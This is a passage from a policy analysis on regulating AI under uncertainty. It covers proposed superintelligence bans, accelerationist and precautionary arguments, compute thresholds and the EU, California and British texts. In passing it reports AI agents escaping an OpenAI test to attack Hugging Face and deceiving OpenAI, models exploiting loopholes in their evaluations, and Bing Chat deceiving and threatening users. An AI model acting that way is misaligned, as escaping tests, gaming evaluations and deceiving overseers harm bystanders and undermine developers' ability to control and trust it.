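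The arguments behind the ban don't support making it permanent. Uncertainty about the path supports a pause while people learn more. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast supports a ban for as long as methods stay roughly as they are, and the 2025 signatories stated conditions for lifting theirs. Gary Marcus, who has wanted an AI agency since 2023, takes a similar view in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone.

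Yudkowsky seems unlikely to have chosen his forecast to suit a policy. He founded MIRI's predecessor in 2000 to build a superintelligence himself, and turned against building one only after he came to believe that it would be deadly. Sanders's case is less clear. In September he cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to halt development, but he had already proposed a bill to stop new data centres in March, four months before the attack, partly to protect workers. The attack therefore can't have created his wish for a halt. But the bill already quoted the warnings about superintelligence, so the record doesn't show that he added them later to support a policy he wanted for other reasons.

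### Can anything refute the forecast in advance?

Critics complain that the camp's forecast can't be proved wrong. If ten more generations of models cause no catastrophe, a believer can still say that the eleventh will. Any forecast about something that has never happened has this problem to some degree, including the forecast that superintelligence will be safe. The camp's premises are easier to test than its conclusion. Researchers can train a model towards a known goal, put it in unfamiliar situations and see whether it still pursues that goal. If increasingly capable models repeatedly do so, that should weaken the first two premises.

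Yudkowsky and Soares would discount much of that success, because a weak model has little to gain by misbehaving. But anyone who counts the Hugging Face attack as evidence for the forecast must also accept that its absence would have counted against the forecast. By the rules of probability, a person's present confidence must equal the average of what it would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If someone gives the forecast a 50% chance, sees a 25% chance of a serious incident this year, and would raise their confidence to 60% if one occurred, then a year without one must lower it to about 47%.

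The camp would be more convincing if its members said in advance which results would change their minds. The 2025 statement comes closest by requiring a broad scientific consensus, but a consensus is a fact about scientists' opinions, and the statement doesn't name any experiment that should produce one.

### A fixed line in the dark

The pause also seems to rely on the predictability that its supporters deny. A trigger of 10²⁵ operations makes sense only if danger roughly follows training compute. The European Union uses the same number for a different purpose. Another Senate bill, which LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises, requires government testing only above 10²⁶. If nobody knows where the danger begins, it is hard to see why either number is better than the other.

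Supporters can answer that the line only has to come early enough, not mark the exact point of danger. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how many chips a superintelligence needs, so they suggest a low limit, with international monitoring for anyone who has more than eight of the best chips of 2024. The Resistbot petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the related point that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone proves a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

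This answers the charge of inconsistency, but a threshold that is cautious now would still become lax over time. If algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every year, as Amodei reported in 2023, a result that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, well below the threshold. Someone would have to keep lowering the threshold, and they would have to measure the trend to decide how far.

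A low threshold also has drawbacks. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would cover even new models no larger than GPT-4, which the public has used since 2023. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The pause has no end date, and how much medical work it would delay depends on how long a new department takes to hire staff and write rules.

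## How unpredictability is used to argue both for speed and for restraint

Accelerationists want companies to develop AI faster and with few legal limits. One of their main reasons for opposing a pause is that it would delay work such as medical research. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) claims that any slowdown will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that an undeveloped AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Accelerationists also argue that nobody can foresee what AI will do, a premise they share with the pause camp.

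### What regulators can't know

Andreessen bases part of his case on the *knowledge problem*, economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people and no central office can collect it. Prices let people coordinate anyway. When a mine closes, the metal becomes more expensive and buyers use less of it, though few of them have heard of the mine. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* applies the argument to AI, arguing that no federal agency can match the distributed intelligence of a free society.

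Hayek's argument works best when somebody already has the relevant knowledge. A hospital probably knows better than an official in Washington which of its tasks an AI could take over. But perhaps nobody knows whether the next frontier model will break out of a test, and a market can't gather knowledge that doesn't exist. A few companies hold most of what is known about unreleased models, and they can withhold it, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. Prices also tend to leave out harm to bystanders such as Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test and no chance to charge for the risk.

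### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank, has long argued for *permissionless innovation*, meaning that people may try out new technologies and business models by default. He applies this principle to AI in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He argues there that engineers discover faults by building things, watching them fail and fixing them, so a law that forbids trials to prevent accidents also prevents this learning. Rules written in advance also miss harms that nobody thought of. He would rely mostly on remedies that apply after the harm, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection.

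Thierer contrasts this with the *precautionary principle*, which he describes as restricting an innovation until its creators prove that it will not cause "any theoretical harms". That is stricter than the version he quotes, the Wingspread Statement of 1998, which calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The statement does not require anyone to rule out every imaginable harm. According to Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, some policymakers in America and Britain now present precaution as a kind of luddism.

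Thierer also thinks that early rules freeze mistakes in place. He cites a 2017 survey by Deloitte, a consulting firm, which found that the US government had never updated 68% of its regulations and had updated another 17% only once. These figures show that rules last, but not that the rules are mistaken, since a rule that still works needs no update. *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation*, also by Thierer, describes a rushed law that left lawmakers "scrambling to fix their own mistakes". Those mistakes may well have been costly, but they were not frozen in place if lawmakers were already fixing them.

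His argument about benefits is harder to answer. The benefits lost to caution are mostly invisible, because nobody campaigns for a medicine that hasn't been invented. If AI's best uses are as hard to foresee as its worst ones, a regulator who counts only the harms will restrict too much.

Thierer accepts strict precaution in exceptional cases, such as when harms are irreversible or catastrophic, and he counts autonomous weapons among them. But he expects most AI failures to be "more mundane and difficult to foresee". Those two claims are in tension, because if failures are hard to foresee, it is also hard to know that they will be mundane. He could reply that most past failures were mundane, but he would then be extrapolating a trend.

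The exception also matters less in some versions of his view. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his position as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat". Losing control of AI years from now would be catastrophic and irreversible, but the threat might not meet that standard until shortly before it happened.

### The Trump administration's case for speed

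The Trump administration wants many of the same policies but relies much less on unpredictability to justify them. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025, describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) lists the president's achievements, including the repeal of Biden's AI policies and an order targeting the costs of differing state laws.

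Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, came closest to Thierer's argument. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he complained of policy that focuses on "speculative risks" rather than "concrete opportunities". He warned that fear could leave AI unused, as he thinks it did with nuclear power for decades. He rejected global governance of AI and preferred rules for particular uses and sectors. But the "unprecedented prosperity" he expects from AI has not arrived either, so it is no less speculative than the risks he dismisses.

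Trump's own argument for speed is based on a forecast. The day after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Trump said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins", as Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) reported in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*. Someone who is sure that the harms won't happen can oppose regulation without Hayek's argument that regulators know too little.

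By November Trump was a little more guarded, telling Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". Reports differ on what he said he opposed. Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* says he rejected "robust regulation", while the AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) says "globalist regulation". Only the first wording would necessarily rule out a strict American law. The accord he and AI companies signed in September doesn't settle the matter, since it relies on self-regulation. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that under the accord the companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027.

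Washington is also willing to require permission in advance when the danger is China. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that, shortly before the speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data-centre operators in five countries to seek American licences for exports of advanced AI chips. The aim was to keep Chinese companies from using computing power abroad. An accelerationist who uses the knowledge problem to argue against licensing models should explain why officials know enough to license chips. One possible answer is that it's easier to find out who is renting a chip than to predict what an unfinished model will do.

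Members of the administration also disagree with each other. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the administration's new task force would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

### Restraint in the face of ruin

Taleb, who popularised the black swan, draws the opposite lesson from ignorance. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that anyone proposing an action that might severely harm everyone must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They distinguish ordinary harm from *ruin*, which is harm a society can't recover from. A gambler who loses his whole fortune, for example, can't win it back because he has nothing left to bet.

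Repeating a small risk of ruin makes it a large one. If each attempt has a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of at least one ruin in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a risk of one in ten thousand, the chance after ten thousand attempts is about 63%, and it keeps rising towards certainty.

Their case also depends on *fat tails*, which a quantity has when a single extreme value can dominate the total. Wealth has fat tails because the richest person can own more than the poorest two billion combined, whereas human weight has thin tails because no adult weighs as much as ten average ones. If the damage from accidents is fat-tailed, people can learn little about the worst accident from a long run of small ones.

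Distrust of scientific models can be a reason for caution. A person who doubts a climate model should expect a wider range of outcomes, both better and worse than it predicts. The better outcomes can't make up for ruin, because nobody would be left to enjoy them. On this reasoning, not knowing whether advanced AI is dangerous is a reason for restraint.

Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle more narrowly than its critics usually assume. They limit it to harm that can spread through a whole system and has fat tails. They include genetically modified crops, because the plants spread and almost everyone eats them, but exclude vaccines and small-scale nuclear power. Andreessen says that the principle would have prevented "virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire", and he and Kratsios both cite nuclear power as a warning against too much precaution. Neither point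 is a strong objection to this narrower version. Taleb and colleagues even say that progress came from tinkering in which mistakes stayed small, a view close to Thierer's.

Thierer and Taleb therefore disagree less about the rule than about whether AI is a systemic risk. The case for calling it one is that developers can copy a model instantly and thousands of products may depend on the same model. But people have recovered from the worst incidents so far, including the Hugging Face attack. Taleb would give that record little weight, but he still has to show that AI could cause ruin. He and his colleagues think analysts can do this by studying how harm would spread, without predicting the particular accident. If so, the argument for precaution relies on knowledge of how AI could cause harm as well as on uncertainty.

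The formula for repeated risks also assumes that the risk never falls. Suppose the first generation of models has a 1% chance of causing ruin and each later generation has half the chance of the one before. The total risk then stays below 2%, however many generations follow. Accelerationists who say that developers learn by trial and error are in effect saying that the risk falls in this way. Pause advocates expect it to rise as models become more capable.

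Another weak point is Taleb and colleagues' claim that the harm from ruin is infinite because it lasts forever, while gains are "necessarily finite". By the same reasoning, a lasting benefit could also be infinite. If AI helped to stop a pandemic that would otherwise have ended humanity, it would save the same future whose loss they treat as infinite.

Their advice does not justify every regulation either. They warn that new measures meant to prevent ruin often create new dangers, and say it is usually better to remove the activity causing the threat. That favours halting a risky project over building another AI to defend against it. It is harder to reconcile with the worldwide chip-tracking system that some pause advocates want.

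### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem of timing. A government can change the course of a technology fairly easily while it is new, but can't yet foresee the need to. By the time the need is obvious, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Both Thierer and advocates of AI regulation have written about this problem, known as the *Collingridge dilemma*.

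Each side stresses a different risk in the timing of regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, warns against acting too early, arguing that the instinct to legislate on new technology usually "outruns its justification". *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) emphasises the danger of acting too late. When harm cascades through a complex system, the case for strong intervention can weaken even as the evidence improves, because an early measure based on poor information may work, while a better-informed one may come after the damage has spread.

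Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed, and he favoured rules that adapt to new evidence, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes flexible rules as one way out and earlier prediction as another. Anyone who thinks AI's effects are truly unforeseeable must rule out earlier prediction, which leaves flexible rules.

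Others propose preparing for restraint without yet imposing it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build up their capacity to act before the risks or the benefits are unmistakable. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls a similar proposal "building the brakes" and admits that using them would delay real benefits.

### A worked example

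Suppose that delaying a frontier model costs 1 unit and a catastrophe would cost 100. Experts put the probability *p* of a catastrophe anywhere between 0.1% and 10%. Delay removes a share *e* of that risk, perhaps because researchers use the time to find faults. The expected costs are

Going ahead: 100*p*

Delay: 1 + 100*p*(1 − *e*)

Delay is cheaper only when *e* × *p* × 100 is greater than 1.

| Share of risk that delay removes | Expected cost of going ahead | Expected cost of delay | Cheaper choice |
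|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 to 10 | 1 | Delay, if *p* is above 1% |
| 50% | 0.1 to 10 | 1.05 to 6 | Delay, if *p* is above 2% |
| 5% | 0.1 to 10 | 1.1 to 10.5 | Going ahead, for every *p* in the range |

If delay removes all the risk, the experts' range doesn't settle whether to wait, because the break-even probability of 1% lies inside it. Under a worst-case rule, which means choosing the option with the lower maximum expected loss, waiting is better, because that maximum is 1 for delay and 10 for going ahead. If delay removes only 5% of the risk and the uncertainty about *p* is unchanged, going ahead is better even at a 10% chance of catastrophe, because delay causes a loss of 1 and prevents an expected loss of only 0.5. Going ahead is then also the better choice under the worst-case rule.

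People argue much more about *p* than about *e*, even though in this example no value of *p* in the range could justify a delay that removed less than a tenth of the risk. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, on the blog Noahpinion, comes closer to addressing *e* by observing that nobody really knows which precautions would be enough, and that slowing down could "conceivably" allow time to take them. Amodei argues for pacing largely on the grounds that *e* is now high, whereas he criticized a pause in 2023 on the grounds that it was then low.

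The race with China affects the calculation in two ways. If America falls behind, the harm from delay rises above 1, and if Chinese developers carry on, an American delay removes less of the world's risk. An accelerationist who is right about the race can therefore accept a fairly high probability of catastrophe and still oppose a delay by America alone. The same facts make a joint delay more attractive, because it would avoid both problems.

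Taleb and colleagues would object to the figure of 100. But if the loss from ruin is infinite, any choice that leaves some risk of ruin has an infinite expected loss. The formula then can't rank a delay that removes half the risk against one that removes none. They avoid this problem by ruling out every action that could lead to ruin. Under that rule, a temporary slowdown would be inadequate unless it lasted until developers could show that AI was safe.

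The example can also show the value of brakes. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, delay removes all the risk, and a government can build a system for 0.1 units that reveals the true figure in time. It would go ahead if *p* were 0.1%, with an expected loss of 0.1, and delay if *p* were 10%, with a loss of 1. Including the 0.1 for the system, the average loss is 0.65, compared with 1 for delaying at once and about 5 for going ahead without the system. Building it is therefore worthwhile, but only if the warning comes before the catastrophe, which pause advocates doubt.

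The choice between speed and restraint depends on four questions that can't be answered just by saying AI is unpredictable: how much risk a delay would remove, what would be lost by delaying, whether the harm would be permanent, and how a government should decide when experts disagree.

### Unknown benefits and unknown harms

The example assumes a known loss from delay but a probability of catastrophe that varies a hundredfold, a bias common among precautionists. If the benefits of AI are just as uncertain, the loss from delay might also vary a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10. Even if delay removes all the risk, its worst expected loss is then 10, the same as that of going ahead, so the worst-case rule no longer favors waiting.

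Accelerationists often make the opposite mistake. Andreessen praises "leaps into the unknown" but is certain that slowing AI would cause deaths. To be certain of that, he would have to know that faster AI will save more people than it kills. He also describes the benefits as a feedback loop, in which intelligence and energy reinforce each other and people "drive them both to infinity", but he doesn't explain why such a loop would amplify only the benefits.

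There can be good reasons to treat the two sides differently, but they depend more on whether a loss is permanent than on whether anyone can predict it. A treatment that arrives two years late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, while extinction is permanent. But the patients who die during those two years are also lost permanently, and a rule meant to last two years may last for decades. Precautionists therefore need some evidence that a delay would end, and accelerationists need some evidence that people could recover from AI's worst accidents.

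Some of the disagreement would remain even if forecasts were perfect. "Permissionless innovation is just about freedom," Thierer says in R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*. Someone who values the freedom to experiment for its own sake has a reason to oppose licences whether or not regulators can predict what will happen.

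## How regulators describe an uncertain risk

Officials have their own interests in how they describe AI risk because, unlike people who oppose licences on principle or demand a ban, they have to run the policy. They must defend a rule in court if a company challenges it and in public if it goes wrong. People also blame them both for surprises they failed to prevent and for rules that prove too burdensome.

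After the AI attacks of summer 2026, members of the House of Lords complained that the British government had never produced the comprehensive AI law promised under Keir Starmer, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In 2024, California's legislators had faced the opposite criticism, that SB 1047 would regulate AI without enough evidence of the risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes an open letter from members of Congress who saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and Governor Gavin Newsom's veto message, which called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

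*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a legal study of the EU's AI Act, describes regulators as caught in a double bind. AI has spread so quickly that they have little choice but to regulate its risks, yet there is little agreement about what form those risks will take.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem similar to the Collingridge dilemma, which it calls the *evidence dilemma*. The report began with a mandate from governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. It argues that AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.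 The Collingridge dilemma concerns technology that becomes hard to change, and the evidence dilemma adds the risk that a bad rule does too.

Carey gives an example from fishing. The EU regulated the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape, because scientists believed this would prevent overfishing. Experts later questioned the practice because it removed the large fish, which were the most likely to breed large offspring.

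Bengio and colleagues consider three courses plausible for AI progress up to 2030: it could slow or level off, perhaps because data or energy runs short; continue at current rates; or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI begins to speed up AI research. The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had found a similar split, with some experts expecting a slowdown and others thinking extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The range had hardly narrowed in almost two years, although models had improved.

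The report makes no policy recommendations, which is sensible for a document with advisers from so many governments. But this leaves officials free to cite whichever scenario in its range supports what they want to do, such as the plateau to justify waiting or the acceleration to justify acting.

The evidence Bengio and colleagues reviewed also stops before December 2025. They judged that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control, meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The Hugging Face attack doesn't refute that judgment, because it did not put the agents permanently beyond OpenAI's reach. They also reported, less prominently, that models were finding loopholes in their evaluations more often, which is closer to what happened in July.

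### Waiting for evidence or requiring it

One response to the dilemma is to set a standard of proof. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and 16 co-authors argued that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" measures. In the journal *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and a slightly larger group, which included Narayanan, argued that policy should build on evidence and also create more of it.

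Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of proof can prevent anyone from gathering the proof. Much of the evidence belongs to companies that have no reason to share it. In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also advise companies against writing down dangers they notice, because an opponent could use the document in court. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.

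Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. *Process* regulation limits how they do it, as when the food company must print nutrition facts. Poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registers of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, whistleblower protections and reports of serious incidents.

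Casper and colleagues call the extra paperwork from a register practically negligible compared with the risks, which is probably fair. They concede that the 15 measures can be a burden, but say it is generally far lighter than the burden of substantive rules. It may still be considerable. Amodei's complaint that minor requirements can take up most of the compliance effort was about Anthropic's own policy, which was a process policy. Critics also worry that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports led policymakers to conclude that stricter rules were needed, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

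Their comparison with tobacco is weaker. They set recent calls for more evidence on AI beside a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress that nobody should act against smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The wording is strikingly similar, but the US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer. The tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence, so its calls for more could be a delaying tactic. For most of AI's possible catastrophes, nobody has comparable evidence yet, so a call for more can be an accurate description of what is missing.

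They have a better case on conflicts of interest. The 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. The five included a vice-president at Meta and several founders of AI firms. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but policymakers should have known about them. The same problem affects proposals to let researchers decide when the evidence is good enough. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give a leading role to an AI research conference. Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers there in 2023.

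The two groups' positions are closer than their papers' titles suggest, and Bommasani and Casper both helped write the 2026 safety report. Both groups would demand more evidence for drastic rules and would use policy to gather it, but they differ on which rules count as drastic. Bommasani's group applies the higher standard to "highly committal" measures, which are hard to undo, while Casper's applies it to "substantive" ones, which restrict what a developer may do. A 60-day hold on a new model is substantive but easy to reverse. Under Bommasani's test, a government could impose it on modest evidence, but a developer could use Casper's distinction to argue for postponing it.

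### Three official texts

Officials have to describe the risk before they can act on it. The EU's AI Act defines *systemic risk* in *Article 3*, which the European Commission has published. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on frontier models, describes the risk in its findings and definitions, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025*. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, described it to a parliamentary committee in late 2026, in a statement his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

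| Text | Risk as foreseeable | Risk as accelerating | Risk as unknown | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU definition | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Extra duties for the most capable models, before any harm |
| SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material risk" | The frontier is "rapidly evolving" | Advanced capabilities may "emerge" | Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents |
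| British statement | Not mentioned | A "dangerous tipping point" | AI may change in ways people can't fully understand | None |

In negligence law, a harm is "foreseeable" if a careful person should have anticipated that kind of harm, even if nobody could have predicted its date or exact form. SB 53 lists a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight among the ways a catastrophe could occur, and Newsom signed the bill more than nine months before the Hugging Face attack. Legislators, like IST, had foreseen that kind of event, although they could not have predicted the message board or the 700 agents. Regulators can therefore call a risk "foreseeable" without knowing its details, and doing so makes it harder for a developer to argue afterwards that nobody could have known.

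The EU definition is broader than the phrase in the table implies. A risk can also qualify because of a model's reach in the European market, without any foreseeable harm. Either way, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities. It also lets the European Commission classify other models on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

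The Act's explanatory notes are closer to the trend framing. *Recital 110* says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. But *Recital 111* describes compute as only an approximation of capability, and says that people may understand a model's full abilities better after its release. The European Commission's guidance, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), adds that the most advanced models may pose "novel risks".

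Carey concludes that "systemic risk" stands in for uncertainty and doesn't identify a risk. In finance, the term means that one institution's failure causes others to fail. In the AI Act, it covers risks as different as weapons and damage to democracy, and the compute threshold doesn't specify which of these the law is meant to prevent. This criticism of the definition is fair, but Carey undervalues the threshold. A developer can calculate in advance whether training a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations, but could argue for years about what was reasonably foreseeable.

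The definition may also miss an event like the one in July. The Act doesn't count models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market as general-purpose models, so the definition probably doesn't cover an unreleased model that escapes from a test. SB 53 deals with this more directly by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

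California's legislature claimed less in its findings than the EU does in its notes. It declared that "there is concern that" advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks, a statement about people's worries that would be hard to refute in court. The law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but gives the state no power to block a model.

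That makes SB 53 largely a process regulation in Casper's sense. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version. In SB 53's findings, the legislature also draws on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) and praises a "robust and transparent evidence environment". Both sides of the evidence dispute could therefore claim that the law reflects their view. Its definitions still leave gaps, because most kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face attack would probably have counted only if the agents' deception of OpenAI showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets.

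Burnham used the feedback framing, warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and that people could not guarantee they would control it. In response, 10 Downing Street announced a Cabinet committee, proposed four principles for an international agreement and asked companies to be transparent, but none of these measures binds developers.

### Power, blame and the choice of words

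Sceptics of regulation suspect that officials describe AI in whatever way gives them the most to regulate. The EU's wording fits this suspicion best. The AI Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, so some model will always qualify, even if the whole field becomes much safer. The list of systemic risks in Recital 110 is explicitly open-ended, and the Commission can change the threshold.

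Officials can answer that a law has to state the risk it addresses. The EU's treaties require its legal acts to give reasons, and courts can strike down measures that go further than those reasons justify. California's constitution has a narrower rule that, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*, requires a law limiting public access to official records to explain what interest the secrecy protects. That rule applies to SB 53 because the law keeps incident reports out of the public record, but it doesn't explain why the law includes findings about catastrophic risk. Even where a law must name the risk it addresses, that duty doesn't explain why the law calls the risk foreseeable or accelerating.

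The three texts also count against the suspicion because the most alarming one confers the least power. California limited its own reach too, by setting the threshold at 50 casualties and sparing smaller companies. Even the EU gave up some of its influence. Carey notes that it left much of the detail of systemic risk to a voluntary code, which AI companies and hundreds of other participants helped to draft. One draft moved threats to fundamental rights from the list of risks that developers must consider to a list of optional ones. Officials eager for power would have kept that decision for themselves, though they may have lacked the expertise to make it.

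The wording seems to depend on who will examine it. Companies can challenge both laws in court, and both call the risk foreseeable. The British statement, which needed no legal basis, refers to a tipping point. Three texts are too few to establish a pattern, but Altman's record also suggests that the audience affects the wording.

A wish to avoid blame may explain the British wording better than a wish for power. Burnham's office said that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected". That is an exaggeration, because *AI 2027* had predicted faster progress on research tasks than Naam found in OpenAI's data. The claim is also convenient for a government under criticism for not legislating, since nobody can be expected to prepare for something no one foresaw. But this explanation is easy to abuse, because a critic could also have accused Burnham of shifting the blame to his predecessors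 if he had said that experts had long predicted the danger.

British officials changed their description of AI risk after new evidence. In April 2026 the technology secretary called a pause in AI development "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. In May the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still promised "robust regulation at the point of use" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*), a position close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that by October, after the summer's attacks, he thought a major cyberattack on Britain "likely, if not inevitable". Burnham was new as leader in September, which may account for some of the later change in tone.

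Policy changed less. In September the government refused to back a ban on superintelligence but said it was exploring narrower measures for national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

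For now, Britain relies mainly on its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models with the cooperation of the companies that make them. This testing also depends on US government decisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked non-US bodies from testing such models, and that the institute had only recently been able to resume its work on them.

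## Laws that can be changed quickly when AI surprises

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law had no chapter on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next year, and the EU's Parliament and Council added such a chapter during negotiations. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the final law appeared in July 2024, and Parliament and the Council amended it two years later.

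A legislature that writes a fixed number into a law relies on a forecast. If it puts duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, it assumes that danger will keep appearing at about that level of computation. If it instead tells an agency to deal with "dangerous models" as they arise, it needs no forecast, but developers can't tell in advance what the law allows, and officials can treat two similar companies differently. Legislators have tried several compromises in which the law states a purpose and lets someone adjust the details. They differ in who can start a change, what evidence that person needs, how long the change takes and who can overrule it.

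### The EU's movable threshold

The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold by *delegated act*, which allows it to amend less essential parts of an EU law itself, without a new law. Article 51, in the European Commission's online copy, says that the Commission "shall" do this when necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission can also add other kinds of thresholds.

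Article 97, as adopted in 2024, sets the checks on this power. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before it makes a change. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend to six, and an objection from either stops the change. They can also revoke the power, which lasts five years and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

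The company must start the process for a particular model by notifying the EU within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The company therefore bears the burden of proof, but only for that model.

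Since a dangerous model might fall below the threshold, the Commission can also designate models individually. Its guidance mentions criteria such as the number of users, scalability and access to tools (European Commission). Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the Commission an alert, with reasons, when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The Commission then decides what to do. If it designates a model, the company can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

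In principle, the Commission could move its threshold within months of deciding to. In July 2025 it was planning to brief governments that September on an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In February 2026 an internal note listed the review among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Yet in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

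A fast procedure helps only if the officials who control it want to use it, and over much the same period the ordinary procedure was quicker. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025. The resulting law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), needed the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, and it took effect about eight months after the proposal, on 27 July 2026. Among other changes, it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems.

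### A threshold can fail in two directions

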